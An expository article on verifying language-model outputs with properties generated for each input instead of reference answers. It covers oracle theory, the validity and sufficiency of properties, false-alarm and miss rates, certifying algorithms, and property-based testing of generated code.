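# Checking Model Outputs Against Properties Generated for Each Input, Without Reference Answers

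## What an input-specific property is

An input-specific property is a condition that a person or a program writes for one particular input, and that the output for that input either passes or fails. The idea comes from software testing. People now also apply it to large language models (LLMs), because users often make requests for which nobody has a reference answer. For example, if a user asks a model to list the primes between 90 and 110 in descending order, the response should not include 91, which is 7 × 13, or put 97 before 101. Both properties can be checked without the correct list, but neither would help check the response to a request for a cake recipe.

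### The oracle problem

A software test needs some way to decide whether the program's output is correct, which testers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues from 2015, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The obvious oracle is a reference answer (or gold answer), a response already known to be correct that can be compared with the output. Often there isn't one, because people tend to write programs to find answers they don't already know. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* points out that for many programs no oracle exists, or one exists in principle but takes too much work to use. This lack of usable oracles is called the oracle problem.

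Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function that takes a record of what the tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle may have no verdict for some cases. They also define a ground-truth oracle, which gives the correct verdict for every case. They acknowledge that nobody can have one except in the most trivial cases, but it provides a standard for defining a practical oracle's errors. A practical oracle can reject a correct output (a false alarm) or accept an incorrect one (a miss).

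Language models make the shortage worse because they take any request in any wording, whereas the programmer of a sorting program had to settle what problem it would solve before writing it. This has little to do with how often the models err. Tang, Liu and Böhme (2025) stress in *Empirical Computation* that when someone solves a problem by prompting, there is no program for that problem to analyse or prove correct. In their preliminary experiments, a small open-weight model, gemma-4-26b-a4b, correctly sorted more than 90% of lists of 50 random numbers but only 58% of lists of 150. With its reasoning mode on, it was close to perfect at the sizes they could test. Wording mattered a great deal in the default mode. The model sorted over 95% of lists correctly when 20 numbers were spelled out in English, but under 1% when given the same task in German.

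Tang and colleagues ask what one can establish about correctness at three levels: across all problems, for one problem such as sorting, and for a single instance of that problem. The third level, instance-specific correctness, is the one that matters to a user with one list of 150 numbers, who can't do much with an average of 58%. Checking the single instance would also expose the kinds of errors they report. The model added numbers that were not in the input, dropped some that were, repeated others, and sometimes left the list partly unsorted.

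To check the instance, though, one needs to know what it required. According to *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), a good task description should state what the task should accomplish and provide a way to verify a solution. In the request "solve x³ − x = 0", the statement also provides the verification, since anyone can substitute a proposed solution back into the equation. (Substitution doesn't reveal a missing root, so an answer of only "x = 1" passes. The primes example has the same gap, and one of its four properties fills it.) The paper's contrasting example is "Will AGI happen by 2027?", where the key term has no agreed definition and there is no clear way to grade an answer. Most requests fall somewhere between these two, and users seldom supply a way to verify the output.

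*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM prompt as both the specification of the input and something that changes the system's behaviour. Whatever description of correct behaviour exists therefore arrives with the user's request, which is the basic reason for writing the checks at that point too.

### Generator, checker and verdict

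The scheme has three parts. A property generator, which may be a person, a program or a model, takes the input $x$ and produces a set of properties:

$$G(x) = \{p_1, \dots, p_k\}$$

Each $p_i$ is a predicate that any output $y$ either satisfies or doesn't. The number of properties, $k$, can differ between inputs. A checker, again a program or a model, decides whether $y$ satisfies each property. A rule then combines the $k$ results into a verdict. The simplest rule accepts $y$ only if it satisfies every property, but rubrics often use a weighted score instead.

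It is useful to distinguish the generator from the checker because either can fail without the other. A generator may write a good property, such as "every number is prime", and a checker that is itself a language model may then wrongly judge 91 to be prime. A ten-line primality routine would not make that error. The generator needs only $x$, so it can run before the tested model (the one whose output is being checked) produces anything.

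For the primes request the correct answer is 109, 107, 103, 101, 97, and four properties suffice: all prime, all in range, descending, none omitted. In Python, with `y` as the list of numbers in the response and `is_prime` as a routine that someone has already tested:

```python
all(is_prime(n) for n in y)                          # all prime
all(90 <= n <= 110 for n in y)                       # all in range
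all(a > b for a, b in zip(y, y[1:]))                 # descending
all(n in y for n in range(90, 111) if is_prime(n))   # none omitted
```

Here is what happens to the correct answer and to four wrong ones.

| Response | All prime | All in range | Descending | None omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109, 107, 103, 101, 97 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 109, 107, 103, 101, 97, 91 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
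| 113, 109, 107, 103, 101, 97 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 97, 101, 103, 107, 109 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 109, 107, 103, 97 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Even here, the generator has to make choices that the request leaves open. "Between 90 and 110" may or may not include the endpoints. This makes no difference here because neither 90 nor 110 is prime, but it would for "between 97 and 109", where both are. The generator also has to treat "descending" as strictly descending, because if the code used `>=` instead of `>`, a response that listed 109 twice would pass all four checks.

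The example is atypical in one respect, because a program that can check "none omitted" by running through 21 integers could also have written the answer. The other three properties are more typical. Checking them takes less work because it involves only the numbers in the response, just as substituting a root into an equation takes much less work than finding it. How much a program can check without solving the whole problem varies a lot from request to request.

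### Other ways to judge an output

Comparison with a reference answer works well for the primes list, where exactly one list is right, but badly for "name a prime between 90 and 110", which has five correct answers. A tester who stored 101 as the reference would reject the other four, while the property "is prime and lies in the range" accepts all five. In practice the two approaches mix. Dobslaw and colleagues found that in two of the popular open-source tools they examined for testing LLM applications, Promptfoo and DeepEval, a test case pairs one input with an expected output and then applies one or more metrics to the result, such as a similarity score between 0 and 1, so someone must still know what output to expect.

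Another common approach is to ask a second model to read the request and the response and give one overall score, say 7 out of 10. The scheme above can also use a model, as the generator, the checker or both, but the two approaches differ in whether the grounds for the verdict exist anywhere outside the model. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model supplies or determines the oracle for a piece of software, and examines what someone could point to in each study to defend a pass or a fail. In 17 studies, the only defense was the model's own knowledge. The model generates something, usually an assertion, that another mechanism then checks in 65 of the 83 studies, and is itself the judge in 16.

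Mughal and Bilal draw the line at auditability, regardless of who writes the specification. A description of correct behaviour can count as a specification if the model writes it out so that somebody can inspect it, but if it stays inside the model's weights, the verdict rests on the model alone. They classified one study as using a specification even though the model had inferred it. This distinction seems right. With four written properties, a user who disputes a rejection can see that the response failed "descending" and check for herself, whereas a score of 7 out of 10 gives her little to dispute. But their ranking of oracles is a conceptual claim about how defensible the verdicts are, and they did not measure whether the more defensible oracles are wrong less often. A model that wrongly treats 91 as prime may well write that error into a property, and having it in writing helps only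 if somebody inspects it.

Software engineers have a better-established alternative, the global specification, which is a statement of correct behaviour that somebody writes once and applies unchanged to every input. For a sorting program, it requires that the output contain exactly the elements of the input, in non-decreasing order. *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs* (Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim, 2025) illustrates the difference in scope with a stack, a data structure in which new elements go on top. A test assertion might require that the stack not be empty after the program has pushed 1 and then 2, which covers only that scenario. A contract on the push operation requires that, in any execution, the last element equal the one just pushed. Test assertions are in effect input-specific properties written by hand for a few inputs that the tester picked in advance, whereas the method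 described here generates properties for any input it receives.

### The objection from fixing x

One could object that input-specific properties do not differ from a global specification, because each can be converted into the other. Fixing $x$ in any specification $\varphi(x, y)$ leaves a condition on $y$ alone, $p_x(y) = \varphi(x, y)$, which is an input-specific property. Barr and colleagues rely on this equivalence in their notation. For a program that squares its input, they write io:[o = i²] and explain it as a compact way to represent infinitely many input-output pairs, one for each input. Conversely, a generator $G$ defines a global specification $\varphi_G(x, y)$, which holds whenever $y$ passes every property in $G(x)$.

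This is mathematically correct, but it leaves out who wrote the condition and whether anyone reviewed it before relying on it. When a programmer writes o = i², a colleague can read it in seconds, try it on 3 and 9, and trust it for all the other integers. If the programmer had written o = 2i by mistake, a test at i = 2 would miss the error, but a test at i = 3 would reveal it, and one correction would fix it for every input. Nobody has ever written $\varphi_G$ down. The generator produces it one request at a time, and in automated use the properties for a given request may exist for only a few seconds before the checker applies them, with no person reviewing them. Someone who reads the four primes properties and finds them sound learns fairly little about what the same generator will produce for a question about tax law.

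Expert review can also miss errors. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification for "the elements common to two arrays" that expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, without repeats, but did not require every common element to appear in the result, so a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. An automated test found that error, and the correction then applied to every pair of arrays. Generated properties, however, need a new review with each request. Lahiri argues that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct, because the user's intent exists nowhere else, so the review falls to someone who usually hoped not to have to check anything.

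A middle course is to write and review one specification for all requests of the form "list the primes between a and b", then fill in the numbers for each request. This corresponds to the level of a single problem in Tang and colleagues' terms. It is probably the better choice when requests come in a handful of known forms, but a general assistant's requests are too varied for that.

Older work on "program checking" also judges one input at a time, but it uses the same checker for every input to a given function. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) describes this line of research, which Blum and Kannan began in the mid-1980s, as considering correctness "on an input by input basis" instead of verifying the whole program. By Mori and Itoh's definition, a checker for a function $f$ must, with high probability, output "correct" on every input when the program is correct,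 and "incorrect" on any input where the program's result differs from $f$. Somebody designs the checker once for a particular $f$ and proves that it works.

### When the output is a program

The word "input" becomes ambiguous when a user asks a model for code, because the code has inputs of its own. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, keep the two apart by writing $d$ for the task description and $x$ for a value that somebody passes to the finished program. For the scheme above, the input is the task description. The output $y$ is the program, and the properties range over the program's own inputs, which need another letter, say $z$. With that change of letters, the general form that *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) gives for such a test becomes:

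$$\forall z:\ pre(z) \Rightarrow P(z, y(z))$$

Here $pre$ picks out the values on which the program has to work, and $P$ relates each such value to the program's result. If the request is now "write a function that lists the primes between a and b in descending order", then $z$ is the pair (a, b), $pre$ might require a ≤ b, and "all in range" becomes the condition that, for every such pair, every number in the result lies between a and b. There are usually far too many values to try, so a tester runs the program on a sample. Valentin and colleagues note that correctness on all inputs is undecidable, by Rice's theorem, so they instead estimate how often a program is wrong on a typical input.

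A property of this kind is global with respect to the program, since it applies to every $z$, and input-specific with respect to the model, since it belongs to one request. The second fact is the one that matters for trust. Lahiri gives the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the correct result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. Valentin and colleagues assume in their formal treatment that each task description has one correct function behind it, but this description has at least two candidates. A generator that uses the second reading may write a condition that every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list. That condition is precise and covers all lists, but it rejects the program that most people making the request probably wanted.

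## What passing or failing a property proves

What a verdict proves depends on how the properties relate to the set of correct outputs. Write $A(x)$ for that set. For the primes request it contains a single list, and for "name a prime between 90 and 110" it contains five numbers. A property $p$ is valid if every correct output satisfies it:

$$y \in A(x) \Rightarrow p(y)$$

A set of properties is sufficient if only correct outputs satisfy all of them:

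$$p_1(y) \wedge \dots \wedge p_k(y) \Rightarrow y \in A(x)$$

An output that fails a valid property must be wrong, and an output that passes every property in a sufficient set must be right. But an output can pass any number of valid properties and still be wrong if those properties aren't sufficient together, and a right output can fail a sufficient set if one of the set's properties is invalid.

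### Valid properties and sufficient sets

In the primes example, the numbers in the response "103, 101" are prime, in range, and in descending order, so the response fails only the "none omitted" check. If the generator had left out that property, the other three would still be valid, but any selection of the five primes in descending order would pass, including the empty list. Of those 32 responses, 31 are wrong.

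Suppose the generator miscounts and adds the property "exactly four numbers". The correct answer has five, so this property is invalid and causes a false alarm. Adding it to the original four properties makes the set reject every possible response. The set is still sufficient by the definition, but only because no output passes it, right or wrong. At the opposite extreme, a property that every output satisfies causes no false alarms but catches no errors. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which scores specifications that language models write for programs, points out that the condition "ensures true" gets a perfect 1.0 on its measure of avoiding false alarms. A generator's false alarms and misses therefore need to be measured separately.

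Anyone can judge a property's validity from the property and the request, but sufficiency depends on what is missing from the set, which is harder to notice. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) describe a test of a sorting function that checks whether the output's elements increase but never compares them with the input's elements. In a case from *VerusEval* (2026), a generated contract required the returned list to have the minimum length but did not require it to be one of the given lists. One set can also contain both kinds of mistake. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted array, where the correct output is −1 if the number is absent. One specification does not allow −1, so it rejects a correct "not found", and another accepts the position of a later occurrence.

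"Casting out nines", a very old check on multiplication, is valid but not sufficient, because every correct answer passes but so do some wrong ones. The method replaces each number with a single digit by adding up its digits until one remains. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors give 3 and 4, whose product 12 reduces to 3, and 156 also reduces to 3. The answer 157 reduces to 4, so it must be wrong. But 165 passes, as does any other reordering of the correct digits. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, trace the method back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra.

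Their survey also shows that the same conditions can be sufficient for one input and not for another. Suppose a program reports the cost of the cheapest route from a starting point $s$ to every other point in a network of one-way roads. The conditions are that the reported cost of $s$ is 0, that no point's reported cost is more than the reported cost of a point with a road to it plus the cost of that road, and that for every point other than $s$, at least one incoming road makes these two amounts equal. McConnell and colleagues prove that these conditions suffice when every road has a positive cost, but they can fail to suffice when some roads are free. If the road from $s$ to $u$ costs 1 and free roads run both ways between $u$ and $v$, a program that reports 0 for all three points passes, because the free roads make the reported costs of $u$ and $v$ satisfy the third condition. The true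 cost of reaching either point is 1. A generator that reuses a sufficient set of properties on a similar-looking request can therefore produce a set that is still valid but no longer sufficient.

### A warning about "sound" and "complete"

Much of the literature calls these two qualities soundness and completeness, but papers differ on which term means which. *VerusEval*, *Verus-SpecGym* and *AuXSpec* (2026) call a specification sound if it accepts nothing incorrect, and complete if it rejects nothing correct. *SpecRL* (2026), *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) and *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reverse the two terms. All six are about specifications that language models write for programs, so a reader who compares their "soundness" scores without checking the definitions may be comparing false alarms with misses.

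The disagreement comes from two traditions. In logic, a sound procedure proves only true statements. Someone verifying a program wants to prove "this program is correct", so soundness rules out misses, whereas a tester wants to prove "this program has a bug", so soundness rules out false alarms. A 2014 blog post summarizes the difference in its title, *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover*. In *Soundness and completeness*, Bertrand Meyer gives the example of a tool that wrongly reports some code as unreachable. The tool is incomplete if it only warns programmers, but unsound if a compiler uses it to delete unreachable code. "Valid" also has more than one meaning, since Vikram and colleagues call a test valid when it runs without errors. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this text uses only "false alarm" and "miss".

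### Verdicts from imperfect properties

Generated properties are rarely all valid and rarely sufficient to establish correctness, so in practice passing or failing them changes the probability that an output is correct but doesn't prove it either way. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 requests correctly, and the properties accept 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
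|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 accepted answers, 63 are correct (84%). Of the 25 rejected answers, 18 are wrong (72%). In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are correct, $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the miss rate, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi(1-\alpha)}{\pi(1-\alpha) + (1-\pi)\beta}$$

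$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\beta)}{(1-\pi)(1-\beta) + \pi\alpha}$$

Meyer calls the 84% figure quantitative soundness and the 72% figure precision. (He also calls the 84% figure "recall", which looks like a slip. Recall for errors would be the share of wrong answers that the properties reject, 18 of 30, or 60%.)

A rejection is more informative than an acceptance here, even though an accepted answer has an 84% chance of being correct and a rejected answer has only a 72% chance of being wrong. Before the check, the odds that an answer was correct were 70 to 30. An acceptance multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while a rejection divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The 72% is lower only because the user was already fairly confident that the answer was right.

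This also means that the same properties perform very differently when the tested model changes. If the model is right 95% of the time and the two acceptance rates stay the same, about 98% of accepted answers are correct, but only 24% of rejected answers are wrong; the rest are false alarms. The rates may change, however, because a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to catch, and the generator may make the same errors. If the properties are valid, $\alpha = 0$ and every rejected answer is wrong, however accurate the model is.

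False alarms also accumulate. If each of ten properties rejects 3% of correct answers, independently of the others, and the rule accepts only answers that pass all ten, the share of correct answers that it rejects is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

If ten properties each reject 3% of correct answers, and do so independently, about a quarter of correct answers will fail at least one property. That share could be as low as 3%, if all ten reject the same correct answers, or as high as 30%, if no two reject the same one. To keep it at 3% with ten independent properties, each could reject only about 0.3% of correct answers.

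Each added property also catches some wrong answers. If each of the ten independently rejects 9% of wrong answers, together they reject 61%, about as many as in the table above. But if 70 of 100 answers are correct, the ten properties reject roughly 18 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so a rejected answer is about as likely to be correct as wrong.

One way to reduce false alarms is to reject an answer only when it fails at least two properties. On the same assumptions, this cuts false alarms from 26% to about 3.5%, but it also cuts the share of wrong answers caught from 61% to 23%. It also gives up the only verdict that amounts to a proof, which is rejecting an answer because it fails one valid property. Each of the four wrong responses to the primes request in the earlier table fails exactly one property, so a two-failure rule would accept all of them. If somebody can identify the invalid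 properties, removing them seems better than requiring two failures.

Whether to tolerate missed errors or false alarms depends on the use. Meyer thinks missed errors do more harm in principle, but that false alarms "kill an analyzer" in practice because people stop reading its reports.

### When nobody has to trust the producer

The 84% depends on which model produced the answers, because the 70% and the 40% both describe a particular tested model. Some tasks have checks whose guarantee holds for output from any source, even someone trying to cheat.

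The best-known example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Someone supplies three $n \times n$ matrices and claims that $AB = C$. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the textbook way takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The test instead picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones, computes $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, and rejects if they differ. This takes three products of a matrix and a vector, or about $3n^2$ multiplications. For example, take

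$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right entry of $C$ should be 50. If the test picks $r = (0, 1)$, then $Br = (6, 8)$ and $A(Br) = (22, 50)$, but $Cr = (22, 51)$, so the test rejects $C$. If it picks $r = (1, 0)$, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ both equal $(19, 43)$, so it misses the error. It also misses the error with $(0, 0)$ but catches it with $(1, 1)$, so two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

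A wrong $C$ passes one round with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. If $AB - C$ is not zero, some row of it has a nonzero entry, say in column $j$. With every other coordinate of $r$ fixed, changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the product of that row with $r$, so at most one of the two values can make the product zero. McConnell and colleagues present the test in arithmetic modulo 2, but the same argument works for ordinary integers. The probability that a wrong $C$ passes 20 independent rounds is therefore below one in a million. A correct $C$ always passes, because $A(Br) = Cr$ is a valid property for every $r$.

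The probability comes only from the checker's random choices, so it doesn't depend on the producer's honesty or skill, as long as the producer can't predict $r$. A producer who knew the test would use $(1, 0)$ could pass by getting only the first column right.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed a general theory of such checks. Its program checker may call the program under test on other inputs that the checker selects. McConnell and colleagues note that under this definition, which Mori and Itoh also use, the checker may either accept or reject when the program is right on this input but wrong on some others. Since a checker rarely rejects a program that is correct on every input, a rejection is strong evidence that the program has a bug somewhere, but it doesn't show that this output is wrong.

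A checker can test some answers that come with no supporting evidence by calling the program again. Two graphs $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A program that says "isomorphic" can supply the relabelling, which is easy to check, but "not isomorphic" has no such obvious evidence. A grant abstract on Grantome describes using an interactive proof for that case. The checker secretly picks $G$ or $H$ by a coin toss, shuffles its labels to get a new graph $K$, and asks the program whether $G$ and $K$ are isomorphic. If $G$ and $H$ are not isomorphic, a correct program says yes exactly when $K$ came from $G$. If they are isomorphic, $K$ carries no information about the coin toss, so the program's reply matches the toss only half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of missing a wrong answer below one in a million.

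A certifying algorithm makes the checker's work easier by producing a witness $w$ along with the output. Suppose that a program claims that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It is quick to confirm that 18 divides both, but 6 also divides both, so that property alone is not sufficient. A certifying version also returns the integers 4 and −5, for which

$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$$

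Since 252 × 4 − 198 × 5 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. No pair of integers satisfies the same equation with the wrong answer 6 in place of 18, so a faulty program, or one written to deceive, could not supply one.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher's software library, LEDA, gained a program in 1991 that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. The algorithm was well known and correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake in the code. This led them to conclude that such a program should give a justification for each answer that the user can easily check. For "planar", the later version supplies an embedding, which describes how to draw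 the graph without crossings. For "non-planar", it identifies a part of the graph that can't be drawn that way. The user needs to understand why that part makes the whole graph non-planar, but not why every non-planar graph contains such a part.

The user still has to trust the checker and the theorem behind it, so McConnell and colleagues insist that both be simple. A rejection doesn't prove that the output is wrong, since the error may be only in the witness. Good witnesses are also not always available. For example, linear-time algorithms can decide whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points, but the fastest certifying algorithm McConnell and colleagues knew of took quadratic time.

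The guarantees would be the same if a language model had produced $C$, or the pair 4 and −5. But in each of these cases, mathematicians found the condition and proved once that it works for a whole class of problems. A property generator has to find conditions for each new request, and the hope that it can depends on a more general argument.

### Is checking easier than answering?

The argument has four premises:

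1. An output is correct because it meets certain conditions, and somebody can state them.
2. A generator can work out those conditions from the request without first finding the answer.
3. Deciding whether a given output meets the conditions takes less work than finding an output that does.
4. Less work means fewer mistakes.

If all four premises hold, a model can usefully check answers that it could not reliably produce. People often shorten this to "verification is easier than generation", which is only premise 3. Premise 2 can fail on the "remove duplicates" request, which has two readings, because a generator that picks the wrong one will write an invalid property however easy the checking is. Premise 4 is plausible when a program does the checking, but it is an empirical claim when a language model does.

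*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) explicitly assumes that checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. Its method gives a model a candidate answer, often an arbitrary one such as "1", and asks the model to check it before solving the problem. To support the assumption, Wu and Yao mention that most people believe P ≠ NP, roughly the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This is weak support because the conjecture concerns the hardest cases of problems that have a quick check. It does not imply that a given request has a quick check, or that a given model makes fewer mistakes when checking than when solving.

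Their experimental evidence is better, though still limited. When they supplied the true answer as the candidate, accuracy rose significantly, which they take as a sign that models can verify answers they would not have found. The models might simply have copied the candidate, but if they copied whatever they saw, one would expect accuracy to vary with the choice of uninformed candidate, and it varied little. A direct test of the assumption would measure how often the models accept wrong candidates and reject right ones, which accuracy on the final answer doesn't measure. The method also helped less on graduate-level science questions than on mathematics, and with it the models got some problems wrong that they had solved without it. Wu and Yao therefore describe it as an improvement on average, with no guarantee for any single problem.

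Factoring answers can be fully checked without a reference answer, and checking them is much easier than finding them. Someone who tries the primes in order to write 8051 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1 will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the response "83 × 97" takes one multiplication. The conditions to check follow directly from the request, are both valid and sufficient, and can be written by a generator that doesn't know either factor. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover well-chosen primes of that size from their product in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

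Suppose a lawyer asks for every court decision that cites a certain statute, and the model lists 14. The condition "none omitted" is as easy to state as it was for the primes, so premises 1 and 2 hold, but premise 3 fails. A checker can read the 14 decisions to confirm that each cites the statute, but to confirm that none is missing, it has to search every court decision and so compile the list itself. A partial search can't prove the list complete, though it can prove it incomplete by finding a fifteenth decision that cites the statute.

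Showing that something is absent is sometimes easier. If an array is sorted, a program can prove that a number is not in it by pointing to two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger. McConnell and colleagues use this as an example of a witness. The proof takes two comparisons, but it depends on the array being sorted, and confirming that requires going through the whole array. Court decisions do not come in an order that would place an omitted one between two known neighbours. A good citation index would serve a similar purpose, but the checker would have to trust that its compiler omitted nothing.

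The argument fails for historical claims for a different reason. Suppose a user asks on what date in the 1780s a village mill burned down, and the model answers 12 March 1784. A generator can derive the property "is a real date in the 1780s" from the request alone. This property is valid and would reject 31 June 1784, but 3,653 dates satisfy it and only one is correct. Requiring that the mill burned down on the given date would settle the question, but that only restates it, and anyone with the parish record needed to check the answer could have looked up the date themselves. If the model cites the record, the citation works a little like a witness, because opening one page takes less work than searching an archive. But unlike the integers 4 and −5, which prove their answer whoever supplies them, a parish record proves the date only if the clerk wrote it down correctly and the model did not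 invent the citation.

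## Executable properties for generated programs

Code is a natural first use for generated properties because, unlike a historical event, a program can be run thousands of times and its results inspected. The request is for a program, and the properties state what must hold between each value $z$ passed to the program and the result it produces.

### Property-based testing

Programmers check such conditions with a technique called property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the Haskell language. The best-known library for Python is Hypothesis. A property-based test has two parts: an input generator, which draws many values of $z$, and a predicate, which checks the program's result for each one. (The input generator is not the property generator of the earlier sections. Here the property generator is whoever writes the test.)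 A Hypothesis test for a sorting program `my_sort` can look like this:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_my_sort(z):
    result = my_sort(list(z))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))  # in order
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(z)                    # same elements
```

Hypothesis draws 100 lists by default, which can include the empty list and lists with repeated or negative numbers. Suppose a model wrote `my_sort` as `sorted(set(z))`, which drops repeats. It returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], and its output is always in order, so the first check never fails. The second check counts how often each number occurs and fails on any list with a repeat. Hypothesis then "shrinks" the failing list by looking for a smaller one that still fails, and would typically report [0,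 0].

People tend to forget the second check, that the result is a permutation of the input. Without it, a program that always returns the empty list passes. The sorting test from Vikram and colleagues in the previous section lacked this check, and so does the quicksort test that *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* uses to introduce the technique and to show what a partial check misses. The call to `list(z)` gives the program a copy of the input, because a program that emptied `z` itself and returned an empty list would otherwise pass both checks.

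For any single list of integers, the two checks are valid and together sufficient, since only one arrangement of the same numbers is in order. But passing on 100 lists doesn't prove that the program sorts other lists correctly, so the input generator matters as much as the predicate. In the example from Vikram and colleagues, the generator never draws the empty list. A generator can also draw values that the program isn't required to handle. Vikram and colleagues show a test written by GPT-4 for Python's `timedelta`, which represents lengths of time. The test can draw a number of days so large that Python raises an overflow error, so it fails although `timedelta` has no bug. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats property-based testing as a distinct skill because the tester has to derive a property from the documentation and then draw inputs precisely enough for a random search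 to find a violation.

Few programmers write property-based tests. Vikram and colleagues found that 222 of the 180,000 packages in Python's public index depend on Hypothesis, a library for writing them. A model that could write these tests well would remove most of the effort.

### Why a property can be easier to write than an expected output

An ordinary unit test pairs one input with one expected output, as in `my_sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]`. Whoever writes the test has to work out that output, which for a harder task means doing by hand what the program is supposed to do. The two sorting checks work on a list of 10,000 numbers without anyone sorting it first.

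In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write complete unit tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks. They then determined by hand whether each faulty test had a bad input or a wrong expected output. Wrong expected outputs accounted for 80% to 91% of the faulty tests on six of the benchmarks. For the seventh, TestEval, their table leaves the output figure blank but lists input errors at 0%, so wrong outputs must account for all the faulty tests. These are shares of the faulty tests, not of all tests, and some may rest on small numbers. For example, the split of 11.11% to 88.89% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, could come from as few as nine faulty tests, one with a bad input and eight with wrong outputs.

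Extensive checking makes expected outputs more accurate, but many are still wrong. In Huang and colleagues' system, four copies of a model with different instructions criticize each expected output. The system then checks the outputs against a program that a model wrote for the same task, and revises any that disagree. With GPT-4.1-mini, this gave the correct output for 57.73% of the tests on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, compared with 46.30% for the best earlier system.

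The faulty tests contained no properties, so none of this shows that properties are easier. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test than Wu and Yao's experiments of whether checking is easier than answering. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 100 LiveCodeBench problems. The model wrote a correct program for 63 problems, and a property that distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones for 87. On the 34 hard problems, the counts were 11 and 26. The comparison probably favors properties somewhat, because a program has to pass every hidden test, while a property only has to separate the particular programs it was tried on. For example, "the result is in order" separates a correct sorting program from one that returns its input unchanged, but not from one that returns an empty list.

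For some tasks, it is hard to write a useful property. If a program counts the ways to make change for a given amount, "the count is not negative" is valid but almost useless, and most stronger conditions on a single count require doing the counting. A tester can instead write a second program that is slow but simple, and require the two programs to agree on small inputs. He et al. describe a model-written program that used a clever shortcut for large values of a number $k$. The property required the program to agree with a plain step-by-step simulation for small $k$. The two disagreed, and the model replaced the shortcut with a different method that worked.

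### Property-Generated Solver, step by step

Property-Generated Solver, a system built by He and colleagues, uses properties to repair programs as well as to judge them. One model, the Generator, writes the program, and another model, or a second copy of the same one, acts as the Tester. In this report's terms, the Generator is the tested model and the Tester is the property generator. Suppose the task is to return the prime factors of $n$ in ascending order, repeating each factor as often as it occurs, and the only public example is 30 → [2, 3, 5].

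1. The coding model writes a program. This one has a bug and returns each prime factor only once, but it passes the public example.
2. The tester reads the task description and proposes five properties, which it also writes as code. One might be that the product of the factors equals $n$.
3. The system runs each property on the public examples, whose outputs are known to be correct, and discards any property that rejects one.
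4. The tester writes 64 inputs to try.
5. The system inserts the remaining properties into the program as assertions. A wrong result now stops the program with an error instead of going unnoticed.
6. From all the inputs that break a property, the system picks the one with the fewest tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads. Here that might be 4, for which the program returns [2]. The coding model gets the input, the output and the broken property: the product is 2, not 4.
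7. The coding model revises the program, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

The third step removes only the mistakes that the public examples expose. If the tester misread the task and wrote the property "all factors are different", the example 12 → [2, 2, 3] would expose the mistake, but 30 → [2, 3, 5] would not. If the property were kept, the coding model might "repair" a correct program into a wrong one.

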